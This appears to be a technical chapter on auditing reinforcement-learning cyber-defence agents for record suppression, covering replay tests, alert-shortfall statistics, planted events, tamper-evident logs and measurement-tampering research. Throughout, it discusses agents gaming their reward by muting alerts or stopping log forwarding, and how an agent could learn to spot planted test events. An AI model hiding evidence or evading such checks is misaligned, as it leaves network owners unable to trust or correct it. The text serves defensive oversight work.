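Their remedy also works only in a simulator. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has these compromise counts in production. Log completeness cannot be measured there either, because the owner of a live network has no list of the events that should have been logged. An owner can score a policy this way before deploying it, but the result applies to the live network only as far as the simulated attackers, users and loggers behave like the real ones.

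## Reading the agent's actions against the state

A ground-truth score counts the hosts an attacker held, but it doesn't show what the defender did. An agent that tries to restore a server and fails leaves as many compromised hosts as one that mutes the server's alerts without trying to restore it. To tell them apart, an auditor has to read each action alongside the state in which the agent took it.

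An audit can usefully begin with the questions that Hicks and colleagues ask about the attacks (how often, on which hosts and of what kind) and with where in the network the blue agent acts most. The answers about the attacks show what the agent had to defend against. Restoring nothing is fine if nobody attacks, but not if the agent loses a server every ten steps. A mismatch between where the attacks land and where the agent acts needs explaining, but it isn't always a fault. In MiniCAGE, the agents that kept the attacker off the servers were the ones that used nearly all their restores on unimportant user hosts.

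Hicks and colleagues also say to look for the answers in the simulator's own record of the network, independently of the learning task. An auditor who relied on the agent's observations or reward would inherit any mistakes in them.

### The step log

The raw material for an audit is a log with one entry per step. This is what an entry might contain for an agent whose reward depends on alerts:

| Item | Example |
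|---|---|
| True state before the action | Attacker has root on the file server; all loggers work |
| Observation | One alert on the file server |
| Action ordered | Mute the alert |
| Action carried out | Mute the alert |
| True state after the action | Attacker still has root; the alert is silent |
| Reward, term by term | 0 for alerts, −0.1 for muting |

The effect of the action is the difference between the two states. Here the reward is almost perfect and the attacker has lost nothing.

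Rice and colleagues drew a wrong conclusion because they lacked separate entries for the action ordered and the action carried out. When the CAGE 4 simulator drops an order sent to a busy agent, the benchmark's record lists only a *sleep* for that step, with no trace of the order. Rice and colleagues added a supervisory script to the two released defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, that ordered a restore on hosts the attacker held. They then tested both against a more damaging attacker than the standard one. The simulator carried out 60.5% of the script's orders on KEEP but only 35.8% on H-MARL, whose agents were busy more often. The script recovered 49% of the reward KEEP had lost to the more damaging attacker and 14% of what H-MARL had lost, which Rice and colleagues took to mean that H-MARL's design was harder to direct. After they made the script wait until an agent was free, the figures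 rose to 67% and 59%, showing that most of the apparent difference between the designs had come from the way the script delivered its orders.

When an action takes several steps, the log has to link the order to its completion. In CAGE 4, for example, a five-step restore ordered at step 10 finishes at step 14. Rice and colleagues first matched orders to completions with a looser time window, which also caught some of the agents' own later actions on the same hosts. As a result, the measured share of orders carried out was four or five percentage points too high.

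Claypoole and colleagues had a different timing problem in CAGE 2. They saved the true state of every host once per step, just before the blue agent moved, so they could tell which side had caused a change only when the two sides acted on different hosts. Saving the state after each side's move avoids this problem.

### Actions by state

With a log in hand, the auditor can count how often the agent takes each action in each kind of state. Suppose an agent looks after one host for 1,000 steps, and each mute silences the host's alert for one step. The numbers are invented:

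| State of the host | Restore | Mute | Anything else | Steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compromised | 40 | 310 | 50 | 400 |
| Clean | 0 | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The agent mutes in 316 of 1,000 steps, or 31.6%. A sensible agent could have the same overall rate if it muted in 300 of the clean steps, because a backup program kept setting off the rule, and in 16 of the compromised ones.

The conditional rates are completely different. The first agent mutes in 310 of 400 compromised steps (77.5%) and in 6 of 600 clean steps (1%). The second mutes in 4% of compromised steps and 50% of clean ones. The overall rate is an average of the two conditional rates, weighted by how often each state occurs:

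$$P(\text{mute})=P(\text{mute}\mid\text{comp.})\,P(\text{comp.})+P(\text{mute}\mid\text{clean})\,P(\text{clean}).$$

For the first agent this is 0.775 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.316. If a weaker attacker controls the host in only 5% of steps and the agent responds the same way in each state, the overall rate drops to 4.8%. That looks harmless, but the agent still mutes in more than three quarters of compromised steps. An auditor who tests against a weak attacker and checks only the overall rate would probably approve this agent.

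The conditional rates still don't show that the agent singles out real intrusions. It may mute every alert, and the compromised host may simply trigger more of them. Splitting the steps again, by whether an alert was active, would settle this. Suppose an alert was active in 320 of the compromised steps, including all 310 in which the agent muted it. If alerts were active in only six clean steps, and the agent muted all six, then it mutes nearly every alert, true or false. If alerts were active in 120 clean steps and the agent muted six, its muting rate is 97% for true alerts and 5% for false ones. The agent hides intrusions in both cases, but in the second it has learnt to tell true alerts from false ones and uses that distinction to hide intrusions.

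Making the same table from the observations is also useful, because it shows whether the agent had evidence of the compromised hosts it ignored. If it did, the policy is bad, but if no detector fired, the fault is in the sensors and retraining the agent may not help.

The 400 compromised steps are also not independent. If they come from four long intrusions, the auditor has seen the agent handle only four intrusions. The auditor should therefore calculate margins of error by comparing whole episodes, preferably many of them.

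Claypoole and colleagues made tables of this kind for two of the best agents in CAGE 2, submitted by teams called Cardiffuni and Mindrake. About 56% of the actions taken by Cardiffuni's agent, the winner, were *remove*, which works only on a host where the attacker has ordinary user access. Only 0.26% of the agent's actions were removes on such a host, or roughly one remove in 200, so it cleaned hosts far less often than the action count alone would suggest. Between 65% and 70% of the two agents' *restore* actions were on hosts where the attacker had only user-level access, and *remove* would have worked as well there without the penalty.

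These actions don't make Cardiffuni's agent degenerate. *Remove* carries no penalty in CAGE 2, so the agent could use it as filler when no other action was more useful, and both agents generally cleared an intruder within one or two steps. On a real network, killing processes on healthy machines in more than half of all steps would be a serious nuisance. The return didn't reflect this problem because the reward has no term for it.

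### Which episodes to read

Tables average over episodes and can hide a rare but disastrous behaviour, so an auditor should also read some episodes from start to finish. Claypoole and colleagues drew each episode as two rows of coloured cells, one for the attacker and one for the defender, labelled with the host and its state before and after each action. In a typical chart, the attacker repeatedly exploited an enterprise host and the defender immediately restored it, throughout the second half of the episode.

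The episodes with the highest returns are a good place to start, because a shortcut that raises reward should show up there. Many of those returns will be high by luck, however. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's own random choices alone make its return vary with a standard deviation of about 59 points around an average of about −190, so an episode that beats the average by 60 points is not unusual.

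A better filter is to rank the episodes by return and again by ground-truth score, then read the ones whose positions differ most. Unusual actions, such as the six mutes on a clean host in the example, may come just before an attack, so episodes containing them are also worth reading. A few episodes picked at random give an idea of what is normal for this agent.

Running the same episode with a defender that does nothing helps show whether a high return reflects the agent's skill or just little attacker activity. A return of −5 is impressive if doing nothing would have brought −900, but not if it would have brought −6. The opposite check uses an attacker that does nothing. Against CAGE 2's Sleep attacker, both agents that Claypoole and colleagues examined slept in nearly every step, although any action except *restore* would have incurred no penalty. An agent that mutes alerts when there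 is no attacker may only be filtering out noise, but it still needs monitoring.

The auditor should also compare the agent's actions, as well as its return, with those of the reference policy. Rice and colleagues supervised KEEP with a scripted rule. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restores were right, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, yet the return with the rule was 333 points lower. Nearly all of that difference came from the penalty for restores, which also applied to dropped ones. When the rule waited for free agents, its return did not clearly differ from KEEP's.

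### The replay test

A table can show that muting occurs alongside compromise and high reward, but showing that the muting causes the reward requires an intervention. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) proposes a general method: put a trained agent in a simulator, change one thing under controlled conditions, record how the agent reacts, and check the result against an explicit causal hypothesis. The replay test applies this method to record suppression.

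The auditor saves the simulator's full state just before a suspicious action, then restarts from it several times. In one run the action has its normal effects. In another, the auditor cancels only its effect on the records, for example by letting the muted rule go on raising alerts, and leaves its effect on the network alone. In a third, the agent does nothing. If $G_{\text{full}}$, $G_{\text{net}}$ and $G_0$ are the three returns, the share of the action's advantage that comes through the records is

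$$\frac{G_{\text{full}}-G_{\text{net}}}{G_{\text{full}}-G_0},$$

provided the action has an advantage to explain.

The earlier muting example supplies some numbers: 0.5 alerts per step, 0.1 points for muting and 2 for re-imaging. Isolation, which is free here, stops 0.3 of those alerts and hides the other 0.2. These are the expected returns over the next ten steps:

| Action | Normal effects | Effect on records cancelled | Advantage over doing nothing | Advantage with records cancelled |
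|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | −5 | −5 | – | – |
| Mute the rule | −0.1 | −5.1 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Re-image the host | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Isolate the host | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Under the test, the advantage of muting disappears, the advantage of re-imaging does not change, and 40% of the advantage of isolation turns out to come from the hidden alerts. Isolation and re-imaging are then level, although isolation looks much better without the test.

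A replay is useful only if the runs don't differ by chance, so the saved state has to include the random-number generators of both the simulator and the policy. The standard CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes only the simulator's, and Rice and colleagues attribute about 89% of the per-episode variation in KEEP's results to the policy's random draws. They got −154 from a two-episode run with the original script. After they also fixed the policy's generator, the run gave −194, identical to the last printed digit on two machines. Even then, runs diverge once an action changes what happens next, so the auditor should repeat the test from many saved states.

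The auditor also has to decide how to treat the agent's later actions. Cancelling a mute brings the alert back, and an agent that sees it will probably mute it again or do something else. To measure the effect of one action, the auditor should keep the agent's later actions as they were in the original run. If the auditor instead wants to know how the agent would behave without the power to suppress alerts, they should let the agent react but cancel every later mute too. The two methods can give different answers, so the auditor has to report which one they used.

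If the advantage disappears, the test proves only that, in this simulator and from these states, the action earned its reward by changing the records. It doesn't prove that the agent learnt to mute for this reason. A stronger experiment would train new agents with a reward that muting can't affect and check whether they still mute. The test also doesn't establish the agent's motives, but the audit doesn't need them.

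An agent whose advantage survives the test may still be hiding evidence, because the same action can help the network and hide evidence. If the reward comes from the true state, muting an alert doesn't affect it, so the test will find nothing even though the operator loses the alert. The test is also impossible on a live network, where nobody can reset the attacker and start again.

### Feature ablation and importance

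Another approach is to explain the policy itself. *DeepXplain* (2026) notes that such methods are still little used in cyber defence, though a few examples exist.

Foley and colleagues tested whether their CAGE 2 agents were trying to defend the network or defending it only as a side effect of some unintended objective. They used feature ablation, which withholds part of the agent's observation and measures how much worse it does. Their PPO agent averaged a reward of about −18 against the Meander attacker. This fell to −781 without the bits that describe the attacker's level of access to each host, and to −45 without the bits for scanning. They then calculated SHAP values, which use a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and access was again the most important feature for every agent.

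Foley and colleagues concluded from this that the agents are aware of the need to remove attackers from hosts. The evidence shows only that the agents use information about compromise. An agent that mutes 77.5% of the time on compromised hosts and 1% of the time on clean ones would also lose reward without that information, because it would no longer know which host to mute. The conclusion is still reasonable for their agents, which couldn't mute anything. In a system where the agent can mute alerts, the tester should record which actions change after the ablation, as well as the drop in reward.

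Blanking an input can also mislead the tester because the policy may treat an observation with every access bit set to zero as a sign that there is no attacker anywhere. The test would then measure how the agent responds to a false indication that the network is clean.

### Simpler surrogate policies

A neural network is too complicated to read, so some researchers build a simpler model that imitates it. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) simulate a policy many times from one starting point and group the runs into a tree of likely action sequences, each with its probability. They tried it on an agent defending a network made up of four local networks of ten workstations each. According to the tree, the agent in most cases scans the first local network repeatedly, and it cleans a workstation only after a scan or alert reveals malware.

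This is useful to an auditor, but the tree doesn't show why the agent focuses on the first local network. The step log can show whether attacks start there more often or whether the agent is neglecting the other three.

The tree is useful to an auditor only to the extent that it matches the neural network's behaviour. Mern and colleagues tested this by letting the tree choose the actions. On a vaccine-distribution task, it scored only 1.6% worse than the neural network, while a rival method lost 23%. They report no such figure for the network defender. Even a tree that scores well can leave out what matters most to an auditor, because the method merges rare actions into common ones when the predicted loss is small, and it stops following branches that too few simulations reach. In their grid-world tests, the default was to stop at any branch reached by fewer than 250 of 1,000 simulations.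 If an agent suppressed records once in a hundred episodes, the tree could omit that behaviour entirely.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports a different failure. The researchers trained a decision tree to copy a defender that applies general rules to whatever machines a network contains. The tree couldn't fully represent the defender's policy because its inputs referred to particular machines.

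### Action profiles against different attackers

An action profile is the share of each action in an agent's behaviour, and it is most useful when the auditor compares profiles across attackers. Kiely and colleagues found that leading CAGE 2 agents earned similar rewards with very different profiles, some relying on decoys and others on analysing and removing. One agent favoured a single kind of decoy against the B-line attacker, but used a wide range of decoys and more restores against Meander. This difference is mildly reassuring because it fits what is known about the two attackers.

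In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) reported profiles alongside a measure of harm. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write rewards for defenders with different styles on a simulated network of 15 hosts. One "proactive" reward gave the defender 20 points for every decoy it placed, while a second version deducted 5 points for each. The model also set point values for a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker, which formed part of the defender's reward. The steps in this table are how many the attacker needed, in at least 95% of episodes, before it first did serious damage.

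| Attacker's reward table | Decoys earn 20: share of decoy actions | Steps | Decoys cost 5: share of decoy actions | Steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stealthy | 35.1% | 13 | 34.2% | 18 |
| Aggressive | 39.5% | 12 | 22.4% | 15 |

The defender that placed the most decoys held out for the shortest time. Treating decoys as a sign of effort would rank these agents in reverse order of how long they held out. The first reward function produced this reversed ranking because it gave points for placing decoys.

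The study can't show how a defender adapts to different attackers because, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out, their attacker follows the same script throughout and only the points attached to its actions change. The experiment compares defenders trained on different rewards against one attacker. The researchers' suggestion that a defender should switch policies according to the attacker's character is hard to follow, because the stealthy and aggressive attackers behave alike. The figures are also uncertain because, with 50 episodes per pairing, the 95% mark depends on only the two or three fastest attacks.

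An audit needs attackers that behave differently from one another, including at least one that is new to the agent. One of Foley and colleagues' agents averaged a reward of −13 against B-line, which it had trained against, and −270 against Meander, which it hadn't.

### Explanations as hypotheses

All these methods can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong, and an auditor who accepts it may stop looking. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) supports this concern with evidence from video-game research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. It identified 46 claims about agents based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

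They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient, which might suggest that the agent used it as a guide. Altering the score hurt the agent's play by different amounts for different alterations, but the saliency maps hardly changed. Measurements also showed no relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they came closer.

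Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, and writing each hypothesis so that an experiment could refute it: a feature is salient, so the agent has learnt to recognise a certain thing, which results in a certain behaviour. Foley and colleagues' finding fits this pattern. Access bits are important, so the agent has learnt to recognise compromised hosts, which results in it removing the attacker. The last step is the one that matters to the network's owner, and checking it requires no access to the neural network. In the 1,000-step example, the agent restored the host in 40 of the 400 compromised steps.

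The same standard applies to the auditor's own experiments. Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the tester intended. If cancelling a mute in the replay test also restarts a crashed sensor, the agent gets new information along with the alert, and the result no longer isolates the effect of the mute. As a simple control, the auditor can apply the same cancellation to an action that doesn't affect the record, such as re-imaging a host whose logging stays intact, and confirm that the return doesn't change.

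## Testing whether the records can be trusted

The replay test needs a simulator and a suspicious action to start from, and an auditor may have neither. The auditor can still detect that an agent suppressed a record if something outside the agent's reach registered the same event. The auditor therefore compares the records the agent can alter with evidence it can't. In a simulator, that evidence is the true state. On a live network, it has to be an independent record or an event that the owner produced on purpose.

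### Alerts that an attack should have raised

A simulator can list every action the attacker took, and its designer has usually set the probability that each kind of action raises an alert. Let $p_i$ be that probability for the attacker's action $i$, and let $A$ be the number of actions with a matching alert on record. If detections are independent, the shortfall in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{\sum_i p_i-A}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

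If the attacker takes 200 actions and each has a 0.4 probability of raising an alert, the auditor should expect 200 × 0.4 = 80 alerts, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 6.9. A record with only 12 alerts is 68 short, which is 9.8 standard deviations and too large a gap to be explained by luck.

A wrong value for the detection probability might explain the shortfall in alerts. Twelve alerts from 200 actions would be unremarkable if the true probability were 0.06, and still just plausible at a little under 0.1. Attackers who delete their files also lower the probability. If this halved it from 0.4 to 0.2, the auditor would expect 40 alerts, and 12 would still be about five standard deviations too few. The detections may also depend on one another. If the attacker acts in bursts of four and the detector catches either all of a burst or none of it, the standard deviation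 doubles, and the shortfall at 0.4 is again about five standard deviations. To check the assumed probability, the auditor can run the same attacker against a defender that does nothing and measure the share of actions that raise an alert.

Mern and colleagues published these probabilities for INASIM, their simulated plant. Gaining administrator access to a host raises an alert 5% of the time, disrupting a controller does so at least 90% of the time, and studying a compromised historian never does. An auditor would need to see 90 of the 5% actions pass without an alert before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 1%, but two disruptions without an alert would bring it to 1% or less. A message crossing a firewall is also five times as likely to raise an alert as one crossing a switch. INASIM's defender can't mute alerts, so fewer alerts than expected would suggest an error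 in the simulator or in the assumed probabilities.

False alerts make the count harder to interpret. At INASIM's default rates, a full episode of 5,000 hours contains about 290 of them. Losing every genuine alert from 90 of the quiet actions would lower the total by four or five, far less than the chance variation in the number of false alerts. $A$ therefore counts only alerts that match an attacker action. False alerts are still useful, because they arrive at a steady rate whatever the attacker does. In INASIM, 100 hours without a single one would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, so their absence suggests that the detector is off.

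A test on the whole network can also miss an agent that silences one host. If the 200 actions fall evenly on 20 hosts, muting one host lowers the expected total from 80 alerts to 76, which is well within chance variation. Testing each host separately is more sensitive, because a host with working logging has only a 0.6% chance of producing no alerts from its ten actions. But among 20 such hosts, there is an 11% chance that at least one produces none. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the hosts in advance, for example by testing only those whose logging settings the agent changed.

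### Why a fall in total alerts proves nothing

Any alert console displays the total number of alerts, but a fall in that total can come from either good defence or suppression. A defender that evicts the attacker after 30 actions leaves an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 alerts. A defender that lets the attacker take all 200 actions should leave an average of 80, but might also leave 12 if it mutes most of the rules. Only a comparison with the attacker's actions distinguishes the two, because it shows that the first record has all 12 of the alerts it should and the second has 12 of 80.

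A rise in alerts doesn't prove much either, because an agent that repairs a broken sensor will increase them without making the network any less secure.

On a live network, the owner can't count the attacker's actions but can count, for example, the connections that a separate device copied from the network or the test events that the security team planted.

### Independent records

The quickest way to find out whether a record is independent is to log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete an entry or stop the feed. If either attempt works, the record isn't independent, whatever the network diagram shows.

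A passive network tap copies the traffic on a cable without taking part in it. A host can't stop the tap from copying its messages, so the tap still records them if someone has switched off the host's own logging. If the tap shows 500 connections to a file server and the server's log contains only 430, the auditor has 70 to explain. Not every connection creates a log entry, so the auditor should first measure the usual difference. A tap can't show what happens inside a machine and reveals little of the content of encrypted traffic. An agent that can re-route traffic may be able to send it around the tap.

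An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones. The owner can keep it on a separate server, under credentials that the agent doesn't have. To make tampering visible, the server can give each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that depends on all earlier entries:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. Changing or deleting an old entry then invalidates every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the server could recompute the whole chain, so the owner should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system. The chain protects only entries that arrived, so it does nothing against an agent that stops log forwarding.

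The log of the agent's own actions is another useful record. CSET asks for an archive of decisions, but that archive isn't independent if the agent writes it. A gateway can solve this if every command the agent sends has to pass through it and the agent has no access to the gateway's files. The gateway records each command and its time before passing it on. The agent's stated reasons may still help an investigator, though they are only claims.

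Official guidance supports much of this, although it was written with intruders in mind. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries. The guide recommends keeping logs on a separate or segmented network, backing them up and verifying their integrity cryptographically. Only staff with a justified need should be able to change or delete them. Under this guidance, a defence agent can have administrator rights on the hosts it repairs but not on the log server. When CISA (2024) announced the guide, it also urged operators of industrial equipment to follow it.

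The guide recommends a common, trustworthy time source and timestamps accurate to the millisecond, because without them an auditor comparing records can easily match a connection to the wrong log entry. It also warns that organisations sometimes take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that many systems overwrite old logs when storage runs out. An independent record may therefore not go back far enough to investigate the incident.

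### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. It lets the operator tell a quiet host from one whose log feed has stopped.

Suppose each of 1,000 hosts sends a heartbeat every minute, and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm that triggers after one missing heartbeat would go off 14,400 times a day. Requiring three losses in a row, which have a one-in-a-million probability, would still produce about 1.4 false alarms a day across all hosts. Requiring four reduces this to about one every 70 days, and the operator still learns of a dead feed within about four minutes. These figures assume that losses are independent, but a failed switch can silence fifty hosts at once, which the operator should treat as one event.

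A heartbeat shows that the forwarding program is running, but the program may be dropping entries while it sends heartbeats on time. If each heartbeat includes a running count of entries, the log server can compare that count with the number it received. However, the host produces the count, so an agent with administrator rights there could falsify it. A heartbeat also doesn't show whether the detection rules work.

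Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) ask organisations to decide how they will check that logging is enabled and working normally, but deliberately leave the methods open. Their *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still a draft. According to NIST's web page *Log Management* (2021), last updated in November 2025, work on the public comments is still under way. The final version that NIST lists is from 2006.

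### Planted events

A planted event tests the rest of the chain. The security team might try to log in to an unused account, on a server and at a time that the agent doesn't know. The server should write a log entry, the entry should reach the archive, the rule should raise an alert, and the alert should stay open until a person deals with it. Because the team knows what it did, it can count how often each step fails.

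Let $m$ be the true miss rate, meaning the probability that a planted event doesn't appear as it should. The probability of no misses in $n$ events is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound on $m$ with 95% confidence:

$$m_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty events without a miss put an upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate, and 300 put it at 1.0%. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have produced at least one miss with a probability above 95%. One miss in 60 events raises the bound to 7.7%, and the team would need 93 events in total, with no further misses, to lower it to 5%.

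The same formula shows that a test is more likely to fail to detect suppression when it is rare. With 60 planted events, the chance of finding at least one miss is 99.8% if the agent suppresses 10% of alerts at random, but only 45% if it suppresses 1%.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Each planted event has the same chance of going missing, and one miss doesn't make another more likely.
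- The planted events resemble the real ones in type, host and timing. If the agent has silenced one host out of 100 and the team plants one event on each of 60 randomly chosen hosts, the test has a 40% chance of missing the silenced one.
- The chain would report nearly every planted event if nobody interfered. For an event that a healthy detector catches only 40% of the time, the alert-shortfall test is the right one.
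- The agent behaves the same way during the test as at other times. An agent that mutes alerts only during an intrusion would pass a test on a quiet network, so the team should plant some events on hosts that already have open alerts.
- The agent can't tell planted events from real ones.

An agent could well break the last assumption without anyone intending it. Suppose its reward includes a penalty whenever a planted event goes missing. If all the planted events use the same account name, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving that account's alerts alone and muting the rest. Let $r$ be the share of planted events that the agent recognises and lets through, and $s$ the share of other alerts that it suppresses. The test then measures a miss rate of

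$$(1-r)\,s.$$

With $r=0.9$ and $s=0.5$ this is 5%, although half of the real alerts are disappearing.

The team can make planted events harder for the agent to recognise by varying them, copying their details from past incidents and choosing their times at random. The team should also keep the results out of the agent's observations and reward, so that the agent gets no feedback that could teach it to tell planted events from real ones. One type of event should be held back from all earlier tests so that the team can compare its miss rate with those of the familiar types. These steps do not guarantee that the planted events look real, but a sample of connections from the network tap provides a separate check, because the real connections in it contain no staged details for the agent to recognise.

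### Checking a historian

The same approach works for plant data, which the auditor can also check against physics. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests data historians as an extra source of logs for industrial networks, which makes it more important to know whether the historian is reliable.

Gaps are the easiest fault to find when the historian stores readings on a fixed schedule. If it stores a value only after a change, a long gap may be normal. The owner can set a maximum interval after which the historian stores the value even if it hasn't changed, so that a longer gap suggests missing data.

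A frozen value often lacks the small random variation of a live sensor. Suppose a healthy pressure reading repeats the previous stored value 30% of the time because of rounding. If repeats are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about six in a million. Real processes can hold steady for long periods, so the auditor should take the 30% from a similar period of normal operation and check whether that period has longer runs of repeats than independence would predict. A recording of earlier readings, like the one Stuxnet played back, has realistic variation and would pass a test for frozen values. To find such recordings, the auditor can search the archive for long sequences that repeat exactly, which noisy measurements almost never produce.

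The auditor can detect a change in the sampling rate by counting the stored values. A switch from one reading a minute to one every half hour reduces the count from 60 an hour to 2. If the historian stores values only when they change by a set margin, the count also depends on the process. The auditor then needs to get the raw readings from another source, apply the approved margin to them and compare the result with the archive.

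The controllers can be that other source. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording the network traffic to and from plant devices that can't write adequate logs, and this traffic often includes the readings. Copying it passively is safer than repeatedly querying the controllers, because many have little memory or processing power to spare. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) likewise stresses that security measures must take account of such equipment's performance, reliability and safety needs. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

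If the historian disagrees with the controller, the error arose somewhere between them. If they agree, both may be wrong, since a controller can report false values. A physical balance can expose this. For a tank with straight sides and a horizontal area $a$, the liquid that enters minus the liquid that leaves must equal the change in volume:

$$a\,(h_2-h_1)=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\big(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}\big)\,dt,$$

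where $h$ is the level and $q$ a flow rate. Take a tank with an area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 12 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 7. Its level should rise by half a metre every hour. If the historian shows a constant level for two hours, 10 cubic metres of liquid are unaccounted for.

Meter errors limit the method. If each flow meter may be off by 1%, the difference between the flows is uncertain by about 0.14 cubic metres an hour, far less than the missing 10 cubic metres. But a constant meter error adds up to more than 3 cubic metres in a day, or a third of a metre of tank level, so the balance can't detect small falsifications spread over long periods. It also can't identify which of the three measurements is wrong, or rule out a leak. An agent able to falsify all three readings could keep them consistent. The auditor would then need a measurement the agent can't alter,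 such as a person reading a gauge on the tank.

### Attacker, defender or fault

A missing record doesn't reveal who removed it. In a simulator, the auditor can first find out where it disappeared by counting events at each point in the chain. This table uses invented numbers for the earlier attack of 200 actions:

| Point in the chain | Nothing wrong | Rules muted | Forwarding stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
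| Attacker actions | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Entries on the hosts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Entries in the archive | 200 | 200 | 30 |
| Alerts | 80 | 12 | 12 |

The last two columns have the same alert counts, but the archive shows that the rules failed in one case and the entries never arrived in the other.

The auditor can then run the same set of planted events four times, with the attacker and the defender each switched on or off:

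| When the records go missing | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In all four runs | A fault in the sensors, rules or network |
| Only when the attacker is active | The attacker |
| Only when the defender is active | The defender |
| Only when both are active | One side's response to the other |

A defender would produce the last result if it re-imaged attacked hosts with an old image that doesn't include the forwarding program. The auditor should repeat each run several times because some faults are intermittent.

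On a live network, nobody can switch the attacker off. If a log feed stops within a minute of the agent's command, the timing is weaker evidence against the agent than it seems, because the agent is most active during intrusions and intruders clear logs too. The gateway's record is more useful. If it contains a command to stop the logging service, the agent issued that command. If the host received such a command from the agent's account but the gateway didn't record it, someone else is probably using the agent's credentials. CSET includes the theft or compromise of defence agents among its security concerns, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss this possibility.

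Faults often affect machines with something in common, such as a switch, a software update or a full disk. Scarfone and Souppaya give the example of a source that produces far fewer log entries than similar sources because its settings are wrong. They advise investigators to look for the reason the settings are wrong, such as human error, an approved exception, a compromised source or a lack of storage. An auditor of a defence agent would also consider the agent a possible cause.

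Some reductions in logging are legitimate. Scarfone and Souppaya allow administrators to reconfigure a log source temporarily, such as when a failed malware attack generates the same entry over and over. They say administrators should do this only as a last resort, make the change as precise as possible, and tell those who run the logging system. An owner could require the same notice from the agent and treat any change made without it as unexplained until someone investigates.

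### Research on measurement tampering

All the comparisons so far need at least one intact record. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied the harder case where every available measurement may look good even though the result is bad. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of success.

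The method starts with a trusted set of cases, simple enough for people to be sure that nobody tampered with the measurements. It also uses an untrusted set, in which some successes are fake and no one knows which. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones when all the measurements are positive.

In one of the four datasets, short computer programs protect or rob a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check for a shiny object, a hard object and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In a fake success, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and alters the vault's code so that the other two measurements are still positive. Fakes make up 10% of the 20,000 untrusted programs in the training data, and in another 15% the measurements disagree.

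One detection method learns from those disagreements. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from cases without tampering. A conflict suggests that someone altered some measurements but not others. The researchers hope that the signs of a partial attempt also appear when the tampering succeeds completely.

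This method did best on a dataset of stories about an AI system that either reaches a profit target or deceives the auditors, but it was far from perfect. It also beat simple baselines on a dataset of edited texts. On programs that pass their tests despite being wrong, no method came near a classifier trained on the true answers. Four methods clearly beat the baselines on the diamond data, but the paper is inconsistent about how good they were. According to the text, none came close to such a classifier, but according to a summary table, they did.

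A network's owner could try something similar. The trusted cases might come from a period when people approved each of the agent's actions, and the conflicting ones from days when an alert was missing but the tap and the archive still showed the attack. Roger and colleagues did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt that the method would transfer easily. They wrote the tampering into their data instead of training a system to tamper, and in two of the datasets, failed attempts leave no strong evidence. The detectors also depend on a model that predicts the measurements. A policy trained by PPO may not predict its logs, so the owner would have to train a separate model for that.

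Lang and colleagues' correction for missing information failed in one of their four cases a year later, which is another reason for caution. Most owners would therefore probably gain more from adding an independent record than from a cleverer analysis of their existing ones.

### False alarms and cost

A security team that already ignores many of its alerts may not welcome more. Suppose an agent suppresses records on 1% of days, and a check detects this 90% of the time but also goes off on 5% of normal days. Only about 15% of its alarms will be genuine. If an unrelated second check, such as a comparison with the tap, has the same error rates, about 77% of the alarms will be genuine on days when both go off. But requiring both to go off will catch only 81% of the suppression, and will miss any suppression that shows up in only one of them. The owner can investigate double alarms at once and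 review single ones weekly. Large discrepancies, like the shortfall of nearly ten standard deviations, don't need a second check to confirm that records are missing.

Independent records cost money, but they don't have to duplicate everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends filtering logs before they reach expensive analysis tools and moving older data to cheaper storage. The auditor can compare the tap with the logs on a random sample of connections. If all 300 sampled connections that should have left a log entry did so, the 3/$n$ rule gives the same 1% bound as 300 planted events. Fingerprints need little storage. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for 10 million log entries a day take up 320 megabytes. The auditor can use them to prove that someone changed an entry, but not to restore it.

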